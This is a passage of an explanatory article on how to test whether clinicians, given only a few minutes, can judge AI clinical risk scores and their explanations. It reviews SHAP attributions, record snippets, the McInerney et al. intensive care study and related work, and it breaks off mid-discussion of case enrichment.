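# Testing whether clinicians can judge AI risk scores and their explanations when time is short

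## Risk scores, explanations and the clinician with little time

A clinical risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a given condition or outcome. Hospitals use these scores to flag patients who may have an unnoticed infection or need intensive care within hours. Many of these systems also display something as the reason for the score, which researchers call an explanation whatever form it takes. The clinician remains responsible for the patient and has to decide how far to believe the score and the explanation, often within a few minutes and with most of the record unread. Testing whether clinicians can do this means giving them patient records under a time limit, asking for their own judgment, showing them the model's output, and checking their answers against what the patient turned out to have.

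### From a record to a probability

In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) built a model that uses a patient's diagnoses, age group and sex at the first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes to estimate the probability of chronic kidney disease within a year. Anyone judging that estimate needs to know which inputs the model used, when they were taken, which outcome it predicts and over what period.

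An intensive care model works the same way but uses data that arrive faster. In an invented example, a model uses the temperature, white cell count, oxygen requirement, earlier culture results and recent orders of a 67-year-old man on his third day on a ventilator. At six in the morning, it returns a probability of 0.72 that he has pneumonia. If the model is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 patients with that score have pneumonia.

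The hospital has also chosen an alert threshold, the probability above which the software interrupts someone. Suppose it is 0.60, so the doctor gets an alert. A lower threshold would catch more true cases but produce more false alarms, so choosing one means weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false alarms. Using a threshold also discards information, since a patient at 0.61 triggers an alert and a patient at 0.59 does not, though the evidence for the two is nearly the same.

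### Three ways to give a reason

Feature attribution gives each input a share in the score. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from game theory. For each input it works out how much the model's output moves when the value of that input becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The shares then add up to the output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the model's average output and $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$. For the invented patient, the average might be 0.30. An antibiotic order in the last twelve hours adds 0.21, the oxygen requirement 0.10, the white cell count 0.08 and the temperature 0.06, while an earlier sputum culture without growth subtracts 0.03, for a total of 0.72. Many implementations do the sum on the log-odds scale, where the shares are harder to read. The shares describe only the model's arithmetic, so they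 do not show that any of these things caused, or even indicates, an infection in this man.

Snippets are short passages that the software takes or generates from the patient's record and shows as evidence for or against a condition. The doctor might see a line from the night nurse, "thick yellow secretions, needing more suction", as evidence for pneumonia, and a line from the X-ray report, "haziness on both sides, favours fluid overload", as evidence against it. If the software copied a snippet word for word, she can open the note and check it.

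A written rationale is a few sentences, usually from a language model: "Pneumonia is likely, given fever, a rising white cell count and new purulent secretions in a ventilated patient." It is the quickest of these to read, but it does not show how much each factor counted, and a fluent sentence can include a finding that is not in the record. Some rationales also draw on material outside the record. Chari and colleagues used language models to extract passages from diabetes guidelines, because clinicians ask questions that a list of shares cannot answer, such as "Why are you telling me that this risk is important?"

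### What intensive care clinicians ask for

In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three resident doctors and four nurses who work in intensive care at a large teaching hospital in Bristol. The clinicians wanted to see evidence more than they wanted to be given a conclusion. One doctor disliked the idea of a system that recommends an action and preferred to see the data and decide. Another would distrust a repeated, unexplained message that a patient was ready to leave the unit, and would find a list of supporting factors easier to trust. The clinicians asked for a short summary, with the detail one click away, inside software they already have open.

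The clinicians also described information that a model may not have. A single value meant little to them without the trend or what is normal for that patient. Much of the information they use comes from looking at the patient from the end of the bed, and some is about the hospital, such as whether a suitable ward has a free bed and enough staff.

The interviewees disagreed about the danger of bad advice. One doctor worried that a list of three options would keep clinicians from considering a fourth. Another thought wrong suggestions would do little harm, since the team would "respectfully ignore" them, as it does all the time. But no interviewee judged the output of a working model, so this confidence is untested. The sample was small and included no consultants, and each group talked for about 35 minutes. The interviews are a decent guide to what to put on a screen, but they don't show whether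 clinicians would judge patients better with it.

### Minutes per chart

Time matters because patient records are long and clinicians have little time to read them. Clinicians often paste text from one day's note into the next, so a finding from Monday can still appear in Thursday's note after it has resolved. In intensive care, they also sort through more than 1,300 individual data points each day, according to a count cited by Coleman, Gotz and colleagues (2020) in *Analysing EHR navigation patterns and digital workflows among physicians during ICU pre-rounds*.

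*Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent measurement of how long clinicians spend reviewing records. Iscoe and colleagues analysed the software logs of 79 attending physicians in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven system between March and August 2022. Across 35,187 encounters, the physicians spent a median of 1.05 minutes on record review and 3.72 minutes on documentation. Review time ranged from 0.28 to 2.45 minutes for the middle half of encounters. Iscoe and colleagues doubt that a minute is enough, given "increasingly lengthy and redundant medical records".

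The figure is probably somewhat low. The logs leave out work on the department's overview board, which the same group had earlier put at about three minutes per encounter, though much of that work concerns running the department. They also cover only the attending physician, but a resident or another practitioner was involved in more than half of the encounters and may have read the chart. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, a commentary on the study, raises similar objections. Even if the true figure were two or three times as high, it would still be only a few minutes.

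The evidence for intensive care is older and thinner. In the winter of 2017–18, Coleman and colleagues watched six trainee physicians prepare for morning rounds and timed them with a stopwatch. Over 52 chart reviews, the trainees spent a mean of 3 minutes 5 seconds and opened an average of 6.3 screens per patient. Individual trainees' average times ranged from 1:34 to 5:18. The trainees already knew these patients, and Coleman and colleagues cite earlier observations that reviewing a new intensive care patient takes a long time. A three-minute limit is therefore fair for familiar patients but strict for new ones.

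Radiologists often start from a one-line reason for the scan. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* covers work by researchers at the University of California San Francisco, who describe radiologists under time pressure having to either rely on that line or read only a few notes. The records in their study held 740,867 notes for 28,313 patients, about 26 each. Most published radiology timings don't measure time spent reading the chart. For example, the mean of 16.6 minutes per examination that Sexauer and Bestler (2022) report in *Time Is Money* is dictation time.

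Physicians take much longer when the setting allows it. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians reviewed complex test charts and took a mean of 24 minutes 20 seconds per chart, roughly eight times the intensive care figure. The patients and the task differed, so the ratio only roughly indicates how much a hurried reader leaves out.

Time pressure may also change how much people rely on AI advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had had little time to look at the problem first. Having enough time after the suggestion reduced blind adherence. The paper reports interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians and did not measure these effects, but the earlier experiments suggest that a test without time pressure will make clinicians look more discerning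 than they are at work.

### Understanding, agreeing, acting, acting rightly

Studies of explanations often report that clinicians found them "helpful", which could be an answer to at least four different questions. The example of the pneumonia patient shows how these questions differ.

- Does the doctor understand the explanation? She does if she can say that the antibiotic order raised the score more than the temperature did, and that this is a fact about the model.
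- Does she agree with it? She may think that thick yellow secretions are a good reason to suspect pneumonia, or that an antibiotic order is a poor one.
- Does she act on it? She does if her estimate moves, say from 40% to 70%, or if she orders a test she would otherwise have skipped.
- Does she act rightly on it? That depends on whether the man has pneumonia. If his trouble is fluid overload, the move from 40% to 70% was a mistake.

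Clinicians who understand an explanation don't necessarily agree with it, act on it or act rightly. A doctor can understand an attribution fully and still reject it. She can agree with every snippet and change nothing because she had already read the same notes and reached the same view. She can also understand, agree, act and be wrong, which is the case that harms patients. A preference survey, in which clinicians pick the explanation they like best, measures agreement at most. To learn whether clinicians act rightly, researchers need to know what the patient had and what the doctor thought before she saw the output.

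### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it shows what determined the model's score, and plausible if it sounds right to a clinician. It can have either property without the other.

Suppose the pneumonia model reads only the structured part of the record (measurements, laboratory results and orders). A separate language model searches the notes for signs of pneumonia and places the nurse's line about thick yellow secretions under the score. Any intensive care doctor would accept that line as a reason to suspect pneumonia, but the pneumonia model never read it, so deleting it would leave the score at 0.72. In this example, the score would fall below the alert threshold if the antibiotic order were deleted.

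The snippet is therefore plausible and unfaithful, and what it conceals is a real weakness. Somebody ordered the antibiotic because they already suspected an infection, so the score largely repeats a colleague's suspicion. For the next patient, whose pneumonia nobody has noticed, there is no order and the score stays low, just when an alert would have been worth having. The doctor cannot discover this from the secretions. The attribution, with its odd-looking 0.21 for an order, would at least have given her a chance. (Attributions can be unfaithful too, since SHAP values are often approximations and depend on how the method fills in the inputs it treats as unknown.)

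The snippet still has some value, because the secretions are real and bear on whether the man has pneumonia. But they don't show whether the model's score was well founded. A clinician may therefore be right to rate the snippet as useful evidence about the patient, but would be wrong to trust the score more because of it. Anyone who designs a test has to decide whether the explanation is meant to provide evidence about the patient or to help clinicians judge the score.

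### What researchers have measured so far

For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 studies that showed users explanations from a working AI model. The users nearly always had medical training. The reviewers coded each study for about thirty properties, which do not exactly match the four questions above, but the nearest matches are close enough to use.

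| Question | Nearest measure in the review | Studies, of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user understand? | Understanding of the explanation or the model | 33 |
| Does the user agree? | Whether the explanation held what the user expected | 25 |
| Does the user act on it? | How far the user's own prediction changed | 6 |
| Does the user act rightly? | The user's answers against the correct ones | 23 |

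The number of studies that assessed understanding overstates how well the field has tested it. Seventeen of the 33 studies relied only on users' own reports that they understood, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Only two used questionnaires to elicit users' mental models. One study in the review also shows that a clear display is not enough. Its domain experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the major and minor factors, but they still did not feel that the model had been explained to them.

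The 23 studies of performance also deserve less weight, because the review defines performance as how well users do the task with the system, which does not require a comparison with the same users working alone. Twelve of the 23 concerned images. Only four of the 82 studies used text as data, while 35 used tables of values, and 58 presented some form of feature importance. Snippets and written rationales therefore have much less evidence behind them than attributions do, at least up to the date of the search. Twelve studies considered speed, which matters greatly on the ward.

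Trust was far more common, appearing in 30 or 31 studies (the paper gives both numbers). Reliance appeared in two, where it meant willingness to hand the decision to the machine rather than following a wrong score. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions.

The widest gap concerns faithfulness, which the review calls "correctness" and defines as the extent to which the stated causes match the model's own reasoning. Only one of the 82 studies measured it. Engineers do measure faithfulness without users present, but the review excluded that work. Researchers almost never measure it on the same explanations that they ask clinicians to react to. Users' trust, confidence and sense of an explanation's usefulness were associated with whether it matched their expectations. If such a match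 is enough to earn trust, users can trust an unfaithful explanation as easily as a faithful one, and only the study that measured both properties could have shown this.

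## One study in full: intensive care records, three conditions, four clinicians

McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, came close to studying both the faithfulness of an explanation and clinicians' reactions to it. They built a model that calculates its risk score from snippets of the patient's record, so the snippets shown on the screen help determine the score. Four clinicians used it on intensive care records after reading them for about three minutes. They gave their own estimates, saw the score, and graded each snippet. The study is small and its language model is old, but its procedure covers most of the steps such a test needs.

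The records came from MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive care data. McInerney and colleagues chose three conditions: cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). They treated pulmonary oedema as interchangeable with congestive heart failure. They cite an estimate that cancer, infections and vascular disease account for about 75% of the harm from misdiagnosis. In intensive care, infections and vascular disease mostly appear as pneumonia and pulmonary oedema.

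### Turning notes into snippets

The model works on the free text of a patient's past reports, such as nursing notes and X-ray reports. The software runs FLAN-T5-XXL, a 2022 language model, on each report with a fixed list of queries. The list includes the three conditions and about twenty risk factors that a clinician on the team wrote down, such as trouble swallowing for pneumonia, a heart attack for pulmonary oedema and night sweats for cancer. For each query, the software first prompts the language model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia. If the answer is yes, the software prompts the language model for the evidence, and the reply becomes a snippet.

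This reduces a long record to short snippets, but it loses information because each query can produce only one snippet per report. The language model may copy a line from the report or write its own sentence.

A smaller model, Clinical BERT, then processes each snippet separately, along with the query that produced it and the report's age in days, and outputs one vote per condition. A positive vote raises the predicted risk of that condition and a negative vote lowers it.

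### Averaging the votes

The votes are on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The score for condition $i$ is

$$p_i = \sigma\left(b_i + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} v_{ij}\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the log-odds of the condition's base rate, $E$ is the number of snippets, $v_{ij}$ is the vote of snippet $j$ on condition $i$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. McInerney and colleagues did not let the model learn $b_i$. They set it from the frequency of the condition in the training data, so a patient with no evidence either way gets the base rate.

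Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is a log-odds of −2.20. If the record yields a single snippet with a vote of +1.5, the total is −0.70 and the score is 33%. If it yields a second snippet with a vote of −0.5, the average vote falls to +0.5, the total is −1.70 and the score is 15%.

Most models of this type add the votes, which here would have given a total of −1.20 and a score of 23%. McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets varies so much between patients. But with averaging, even an irrelevant snippet changes the score. If the second snippet had a vote of zero, the average would be +0.75 and the score would fall from 33% to 19%, although that snippet gives the clinician no evidence against pneumonia.

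This dilution may explain why the real votes were so much larger than those in the example. McInerney and colleagues' histogram of the votes of generated snippets has an axis running from −50 to 125. If one snippet in a record of 50 has a vote of +75 and the others have votes of zero, the average is +1.5 and the score is again 33%. But the screen also showed the risk calculated from each snippet alone, which for this snippet would be almost 100%. The researchers suspected that strong votes were compensating for the many snippets that contributed nothing, or that their sorting method favoured extreme votes. They told the clinicians to treat the size of a snippet's effect cautiously and to judge mostly its direction.

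The order of the snippets matters because clinicians don't have time to read dozens of them. For each snippet, the software squares the votes on the three conditions and takes the mean, then shows the snippets with the highest values first. A snippet with votes of +3, 0 and 0 gets a value of 3, while one with +1.5 on all three gets 2.25. Squaring therefore ranks snippets that bear strongly on one condition above those that bear a little on several. It also ranks evidence against a condition as high as equally strong evidence for it.

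The explanation is faithful in that anyone can remove a snippet and calculate exactly how the score changes. But a snippet can misstate the report it came from, and the screen doesn't show why Clinical BERT gave it a particular vote. The clinicians also looked at only about three snippets per case, though the model became less accurate when the researchers limited it to fewer than 20.

The additive form makes the model easier to adapt to hospitals with different patients. If the base rate is 20% instead of 10%, an engineer can change $b_i$ to −1.39 and leave everything else alone, and the single snippet with a vote of +1.5 gives 53%. This assumes that the snippet means the same thing in both hospitals. However, an additive model cannot represent two findings that matter only in combination.

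### A reference standard from later notes

The researchers needed each patient's eventual diagnosis to train and test the model. They cut each record at a random moment and gave the model only the earlier part. FLAN-T5-XXL searched the later reports for confident diagnoses, and the software matched its answers to the three conditions. McInerney and colleagues preferred this to hospitals' discharge diagnosis codes, which are often inaccurate and don't show when during the stay the diagnosis became clear.

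Clinicians checked 62 of these labels against the reports: 29 for pulmonary oedema, 19 for pneumonia and 14 for cancer. About 80% or more were correct for each condition. All four clinicians judged eight of the labels, and they agreed well on whether a label was correct (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they did not look for diagnoses that the language model had missed, so the absence of a label is weak evidence that a patient did not have the condition. A correct label shows only that a later note stated the diagnosis with confidence, and the doctor who wrote the note could have been wrong.

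### What the clinicians did

The team sampled 24 cases for the clinicians so that each had an even chance of including at least one of the three conditions. Nearly all the cases had more than ten reports, and a typical one had about 26. The interface simulated opening an intensive care patient's record for the first time.

1. The clinician read the record quickly. The instruction was to take a few minutes, and the software recorded the time, which averaged almost 3 minutes. After this the clinician could still open the notes, but the researchers discouraged it.
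2. The clinician stated whether the record already contained an explicit diagnosis. If it did, the case ended there, since the study concerned patients whose diagnosis was still unclear.
3. The clinician rated each of the three conditions as unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. The software hid all model output until this point to avoid biasing the estimate.
4. The software showed the model's risk scores, and the clinician said whether they matched intuition.
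5. The software showed the snippets one at a time, each with the risk calculated from that snippet alone. The clinician graded its usefulness for each condition. For a useful snippet, the clinician also said whether its effect on the risk matched intuition and whether it was familiar from the first reading.
6. After two snippets, the clinician could stop or ask for more, up to a maximum of ten.
7. The clinician said whether any of the evidence had changed the original estimate.

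The researchers compared three ways of producing and ordering the snippets. Their own method used generated snippets sorted by vote. The second skipped the language model, treated the last 1,000 sentences of the record as snippets and sorted those by vote. The third used generated snippets but sorted them by confidence, which is the probability the language model assigned to the wording of its answer. Up to three clinicians worked on each case, each with a different, randomly assigned method. After removing 21 near-duplicates, the researchers had 58 readings and 164 graded snippets.

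### How useful the snippets were

The table gives the share of snippets that each clinician rated useful or very useful for at least one condition. The counts are calculated from the percentages and totals that McInerney and colleagues published.

| Clinician | Generated snippets, sorted by vote | Raw sentences, sorted by vote | Generated snippets, sorted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 1 of 20 (5.0%) |
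| 2 | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) | 3 of 6 (50.0%) |
| 3 | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (41.7%) | 4 of 20 (20.0%) | 3 of 16 (18.8%) |
| Mean of the four | 37.8% | 25.6% | 24.2% |

The researchers' method did best on average and for three of the four clinicians. Clinician 2 ranked the methods in the opposite order, but rated only five or six snippets for two of them. McInerney and colleagues concluded that both parts of their method, generating the snippets and sorting them by vote, were necessary. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but 20 useful snippets for their method against 13 and 10 for the other two is weak evidence for a firm ranking.

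Even the best method mostly produced snippets that the clinicians considered weakly related or irrelevant. Over its 20 readings, it supplied 20 useful snippets, or one per patient. Whether that is worth the time depends on whether the clinician already knew the information. With all three methods, the clinicians found some useful and very useful snippets that they did not remember from their first reading. This is the study's best argument for showing snippets, because the clinicians had missed things in a three-minute reading that they considered important a few minutes later.

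The clinicians also found the model's output fairly intuitive. Their approval was slightly higher for the effects of single snippets than for the overall scores, but snippets were easier to judge because the clinicians mostly had to consider whether a snippet pushed the risk up or down, rather than whether the risk was the right size.

### Five false snippets

The clinicians graded 108 generated snippets, 42 of which were in the language model's own words. A clinician later compared these 42 with the reports they came from and found five that were wholly or partly false.

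One false snippet said that the patient had a bleeding colon lesion, when the report said that the patient no longer had it. Another gave a history of heart failure based on a truncated report that mentioned only bypass surgery. A third gave a history of sepsis based on "R/O sepsis", which means that doctors wanted to rule it out. One of the two partly false snippets described a breast mass that appeared only in the report's header. In the other, the language model called a pituitary adenoma a brain tumour.

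The clinicians had rated three of the five as useful: the colon lesion, the heart failure and the brain tumour. All three came from the researchers' own method. If that method's total of 20 useful snippets includes them, 3 of the 20 were at least partly false.

The clinicians also said they had seen four of the five during their first reading. McInerney and colleagues think these statements may have been true of the patient at another time, so the clinicians could have read something similar elsewhere in the record. That would make the errors hard to catch, because a clinician who half-remembers a finding has little reason to check it. A hospital should not assume that a clinician who has just read the record will notice a false snippet.

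### Seven changes of mind

The clinicians changed an estimate in seven of the 58 readings. Clinician 4 accounted for four of the seven.

| Method | What the snippet reported | Change in the estimate | Condition found in later notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, by confidence | Extensive consolidation in the right lung | Pneumonia: unlikely to somewhat likely | Pneumonia |
| Generated, by confidence | Atrial fibrillation; "at risk of pulmonary edema" | Pulmonary oedema: unlikely to somewhat likely | Pulmonary oedema |
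| Raw sentences, by vote | Basal cell skin cancer | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | Pulmonary oedema |
| Raw sentences, by vote | Patient waiting for a biopsy | Cancer: unlikely to somewhat likely | Pulmonary oedema |
| Raw sentences, by vote | Opacities low in both lungs, possibly pneumonia | Pneumonia: somewhat to very likely; pulmonary oedema: somewhat likely to unlikely | None of the three |
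| Generated, by vote | Chest X-ray showing pneumonia | Pneumonia: somewhat to very likely | None of the three |
| Generated, by vote | History of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | None of the three |

Two of the seven changes were towards a diagnosis that appeared in the later notes. McInerney and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that snippets might help clinicians catch more true cases but also cause more false alarms. They called for more data.

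The other five changes were not necessarily mistakes. Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia is a cancer, so a clinician who learns that the patient has a history of it has good reason to raise the estimate, whatever is in the later notes. The chest X-ray snippet likewise names pneumonia. The researchers never checked for missed diagnoses, so we can't tell from the labels whether these changes were errors. The skin cancer is difficult for a different reason. The study asked about "cancer" without separating a basal cell carcinoma, which rarely threatens life, from a disease that might explain why someone is in intensive care.

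The leukaemia case also shows a weakness in the procedure. The clinician must have answered that the record contained no explicit diagnosis, or the case would have ended at the second step. But the clinician gave that answer after the same hurried reading in which they missed the leukaemia. Anyone who repeats the study should have a second person screen the cases without time pressure.

McInerney and colleagues use the snippet about atrial fibrillation as their example of how the system could work in practice. Most of it is worded like a heart tracing report. Its last sentence, "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema", looks more like the language model's own conclusion, since one of the prompts asked why the patient was at risk of the condition. The clinician may have responded to the finding, the conclusion or both. The clinician's estimate moved in the right direction, but a wrong conclusion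 in the same place might also have moved it.

The usefulness ratings also did not match the changes of mind. The method whose snippets clinicians rated least useful produced both changes towards a later diagnosis. With only seven events, this could easily be chance, but it means the study's main result, the 37.8%, cannot be taken as evidence that the snippets improved anyone's judgment.

### How accurate the score was

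The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Expressed as a percentage, it is 50 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect model. The additive model reached 73.3 when it used generated snippets and 79.5 when it used sentences from the whole record.

The additive form itself lowered performance very little by this measure. Clinical Longformer, a conventional model with no built-in explanation, scored 79.6 on the whole record, and a conventional model using the generated snippets scored 74.0. Nearly all of the drop came from replacing the record with snippets. The version that clinicians found most useful to read therefore gave less accurate risk scores.

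AUROC also doesn't show how few cases the additive model detected. With generated snippets, it detected only 15.0% of the true cases, and 53.6% of its positive predictions were correct. With the whole record, it detected 20.5% of the true cases, compared with 28.8% for Clinical Longformer. These figures depend on the cut-off, and a hospital could choose a lower one, but they are still a reason to doubt the claim that the additive form doesn't reduce performance.

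### Limits of the study

The four clinicians were co-authors, so they knew the purpose of the study and had an interest in the system. Some may also have been able to tell the methods apart, since raw sentences from a record look different from a language model's prose. Random assignment does not correct for any resulting bias. Outside clinicians might have graded more harshly or disagreed more. The study can't show how much clinicians disagree about snippets, because no two graded the same case with the same method.

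The researchers did not report how accurate the clinicians' estimates were before or after they saw the output. The three-level scale would also have missed smaller changes, since a clinician could move from 5% to 20% and still answer "unlikely". All the cases came from one dataset. McInerney and colleagues worried that such a system might add to clinicians' workload, but their design could not test this.

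FLAN-T5-XXL, the language model in the study, dates from 2022, and current models would probably not misread "R/O sepsis" as a history of sepsis. The share of false snippets and the accuracy of the scores are therefore a poor guide to a system that a hospital might buy today. The findings about clinicians will probably stay relevant for longer, because the tendency to accept a familiar-sounding statement does not depend on which model wrote it.

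### Later studies

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) have since updated the model in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*. They use the same averaged sum of log-odds with newer language models, but give one vote to each section of a note, such as the medical history or the physical examination. The sections can come straight from the record, so the model does not need generated snippets. Their best additive model predicted deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes with an AUROC of 86.2, compared with 87.4 for the same language model without the additive form. They also tested a version with extra votes for pairs of sections, for cases where a laboratory value matters only at a certain age. A section is much larger than a snippet, though, so a clinician who learns that "medical history" raised the risk still has to find out which part of it did.

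Several groups have repeated parts of the clinical procedure. The 2026 study *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* is the closest in setting. Clinicians received a file with a patient's data and a heart tracing and answered yes or no for four outcomes. They then saw the model's probabilities for the same patients and could revise their answers. This tests the effect of a score without snippets, and yes-or-no answers capture even fewer changes of mind than a three-level scale.

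In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a senior endocrinologist read each patient's last two notes, judged the risk of type 2 diabetes, and judged it again after reading a language model's explanation. The endocrinologist never changed a judgment, which the researchers took as a sign that the explanations were not unduly persuasive.

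The four cases described in detail can't support much of a conclusion. The endocrinologist and the model agreed in two of them, including the only case the endocrinologist got wrong. In the other two, the model was wrong and the endocrinologist was right to ignore it. None of the four could therefore have shown whether a good explanation corrects a mistaken clinician. The endocrinologist's comments are more informative than the count, since they point out that one explanation had put a glucose value under the heading of high triglycerides.

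Other recent work has collected ratings of explanations. In *TRIAGE* (2026), two clinicians rated 120 written rationales for risk predictions, and the researchers then tried to extend the ratings using language models. When the models used the clinicians' scoring guide, their scores barely differed between methods, so the researchers switched to a ten-point scale for diagnostic reasoning. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025), clinicians reviewing a heart failure system generally liked its explanations but found some too long in complex cases.

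The biggest improvement on the procedure comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited, rated whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The instructions above every rating were to judge the support separately from whether the answer was right. Because every question had a known answer, the researchers could mark all 736 decisions as right or wrong both before and after the physicians saw the AI's answer.

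Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues then looked at how these changes related to the ratings of the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
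| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. McInerney and colleagues had found three false snippets that clinicians considered useful, but had too few cases to learn how such snippets affect a diagnosis. The dermatology figures suggest that convincing support for a wrong answer can do considerable harm, even in a study where the AI helped on average.

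The sources may not have caused the changes, because the physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, and someone already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. The wrong-answer comparison also includes only 48 decisions. The physicians answered short questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment, without having to search a long record first. A version with intensive care records would need the dermatology study's larger panel and known answers, along with the three-minute reading that McInerney and colleagues began with.

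## Choosing the cases and setting the time limit

Researchers testing clinicians on real patients' records have to decide what counts as the right answer, because hospital records, unlike multiple-choice questions, don't come with an answer key. They also have to decide where each record stops, how many of the patients should have the condition and how long each clinician gets. Any of these choices can make the same clinicians and the same AI look better or worse.

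### Where to cut the record

The patient's record should be cut off after the first signs of the illness but before anyone has named it. For the invented pneumonia patient, six in the morning on his third day works well. The night nurse has recorded thick secretions, the X-ray report suggests fluid overload, and no note mentions pneumonia yet. A day earlier, there may be no signs to find. By noon, the day team may have written down the diagnosis, and the test would only show whether clinicians can find it in the notes.

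McInerney and colleagues cut patient records at random moments, which is simple but can leave cases where the diagnosis is already explicit or not yet detectable. Researchers can instead cut each record at a fixed time, say six hours, before the first note that names the condition. This gives more usable cases, but patients who never had the condition have no such note. If researchers cut those patients' records at discharge, they will be longer and end with plans for going home, which clinicians may notice. It is safer to cut each of them at the same hour of the stay as the record of a matched patient who had the condition.

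Even when a patient's record is cut off at the right time, it can still contain the answer, a problem known as leakage. A doctor might start a note at 5:30 and finish it at 11:00, after seeing the X-ray report, while the software files it under 5:30. A laboratory might file a culture result under the hour when the nurse took the sample, though the bacteria grew two days later. Researchers should keep only what a clinician could have read at the cutoff, and drop any entry whose completion time they can't establish.

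If the admission diagnosis reads "pneumonia", the case cannot test whether clinicians can detect pneumonia. The field also contains hindsight if hospital staff revise it later, even though it sits at the top of the record and looks like early information. Deleting it makes the record less realistic, so it is better to pick patients who were admitted for something else, such as a hip fracture, and developed pneumonia afterwards. An antibiotic order reveals a colleague's suspicion, but a clinician on the ward would see it too, so it should stay in the record. Researchers can report results separately for cases with and without such an order.

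Records that leak the outcome can distort the comparison in either direction. Clinicians who see the leaked information do well alone, which leaves the AI little to add. If only the model has access to it, the risk score looks more accurate than it will be on the ward. Before the test, someone who knows the outcomes and has no time limit should read every truncated record and look for anything that reveals the outcome.

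### What counts as the right answer

| Reference standard | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Cheap and available for most patients | Often inaccurate, and silent on when the diagnosis became clear |
| Labels from later notes | Show when a doctor first named the condition; software can extract thousands | Repeat the treating doctors' mistakes; a missing label doesn't rule the condition out |
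| Expert panel | Can weigh the whole record, including the response to treatment | Slow; experts disagree and have the benefit of hindsight |
| Observed outcome | Hard to dispute, as with a death or an operation | Treatment can prevent the outcome, and a treatment given is not always a treatment needed |

Because of the last weakness, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) used two reference standards in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They tested decision support for treating injured children, asking clinicians whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. For neurosurgery, the standard was whether the patient had received it. Receiving a transfusion was not a reliable sign of needing one, because doctors often transfuse patients unnecessarily and some patients die of bleeding before they get any blood. A surgeon and an emergency physician therefore read the charts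 independently and judged whether each patient had needed blood.

The two physicians disagreed on four of 28 cases, which the researchers dropped. Dropping them makes the answer key more reliable but also removes cases that experts find difficult, where a clinician might most want advice. A better approach is to keep such cases and report the results with and without them.

Errors in the reference standard also lower the score of a clinician who judges every case correctly. Suppose software finds 20 cases of pneumonia in later notes and 80% of those labels are correct, roughly the rate McInerney and colleagues found. A clinician who judges all 20 patients correctly will score only 16. A model trained on similar labels may score higher by learning their errors. For a test with a few dozen cases, two clinicians can check every label by hand, and they should do so without seeing the AI's output.

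### When half the patients are ill

If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 24 records will include two or three cases. To get 12 cases, researchers would need about 120 records, which would take a clinician six hours at three minutes each. Most studies, including the one by McInerney and colleagues, therefore enrich the sample with a higher proportion of positive cases than a ward would have.

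Enrichment changes what a good estimate is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a condition after seeing the evidence are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

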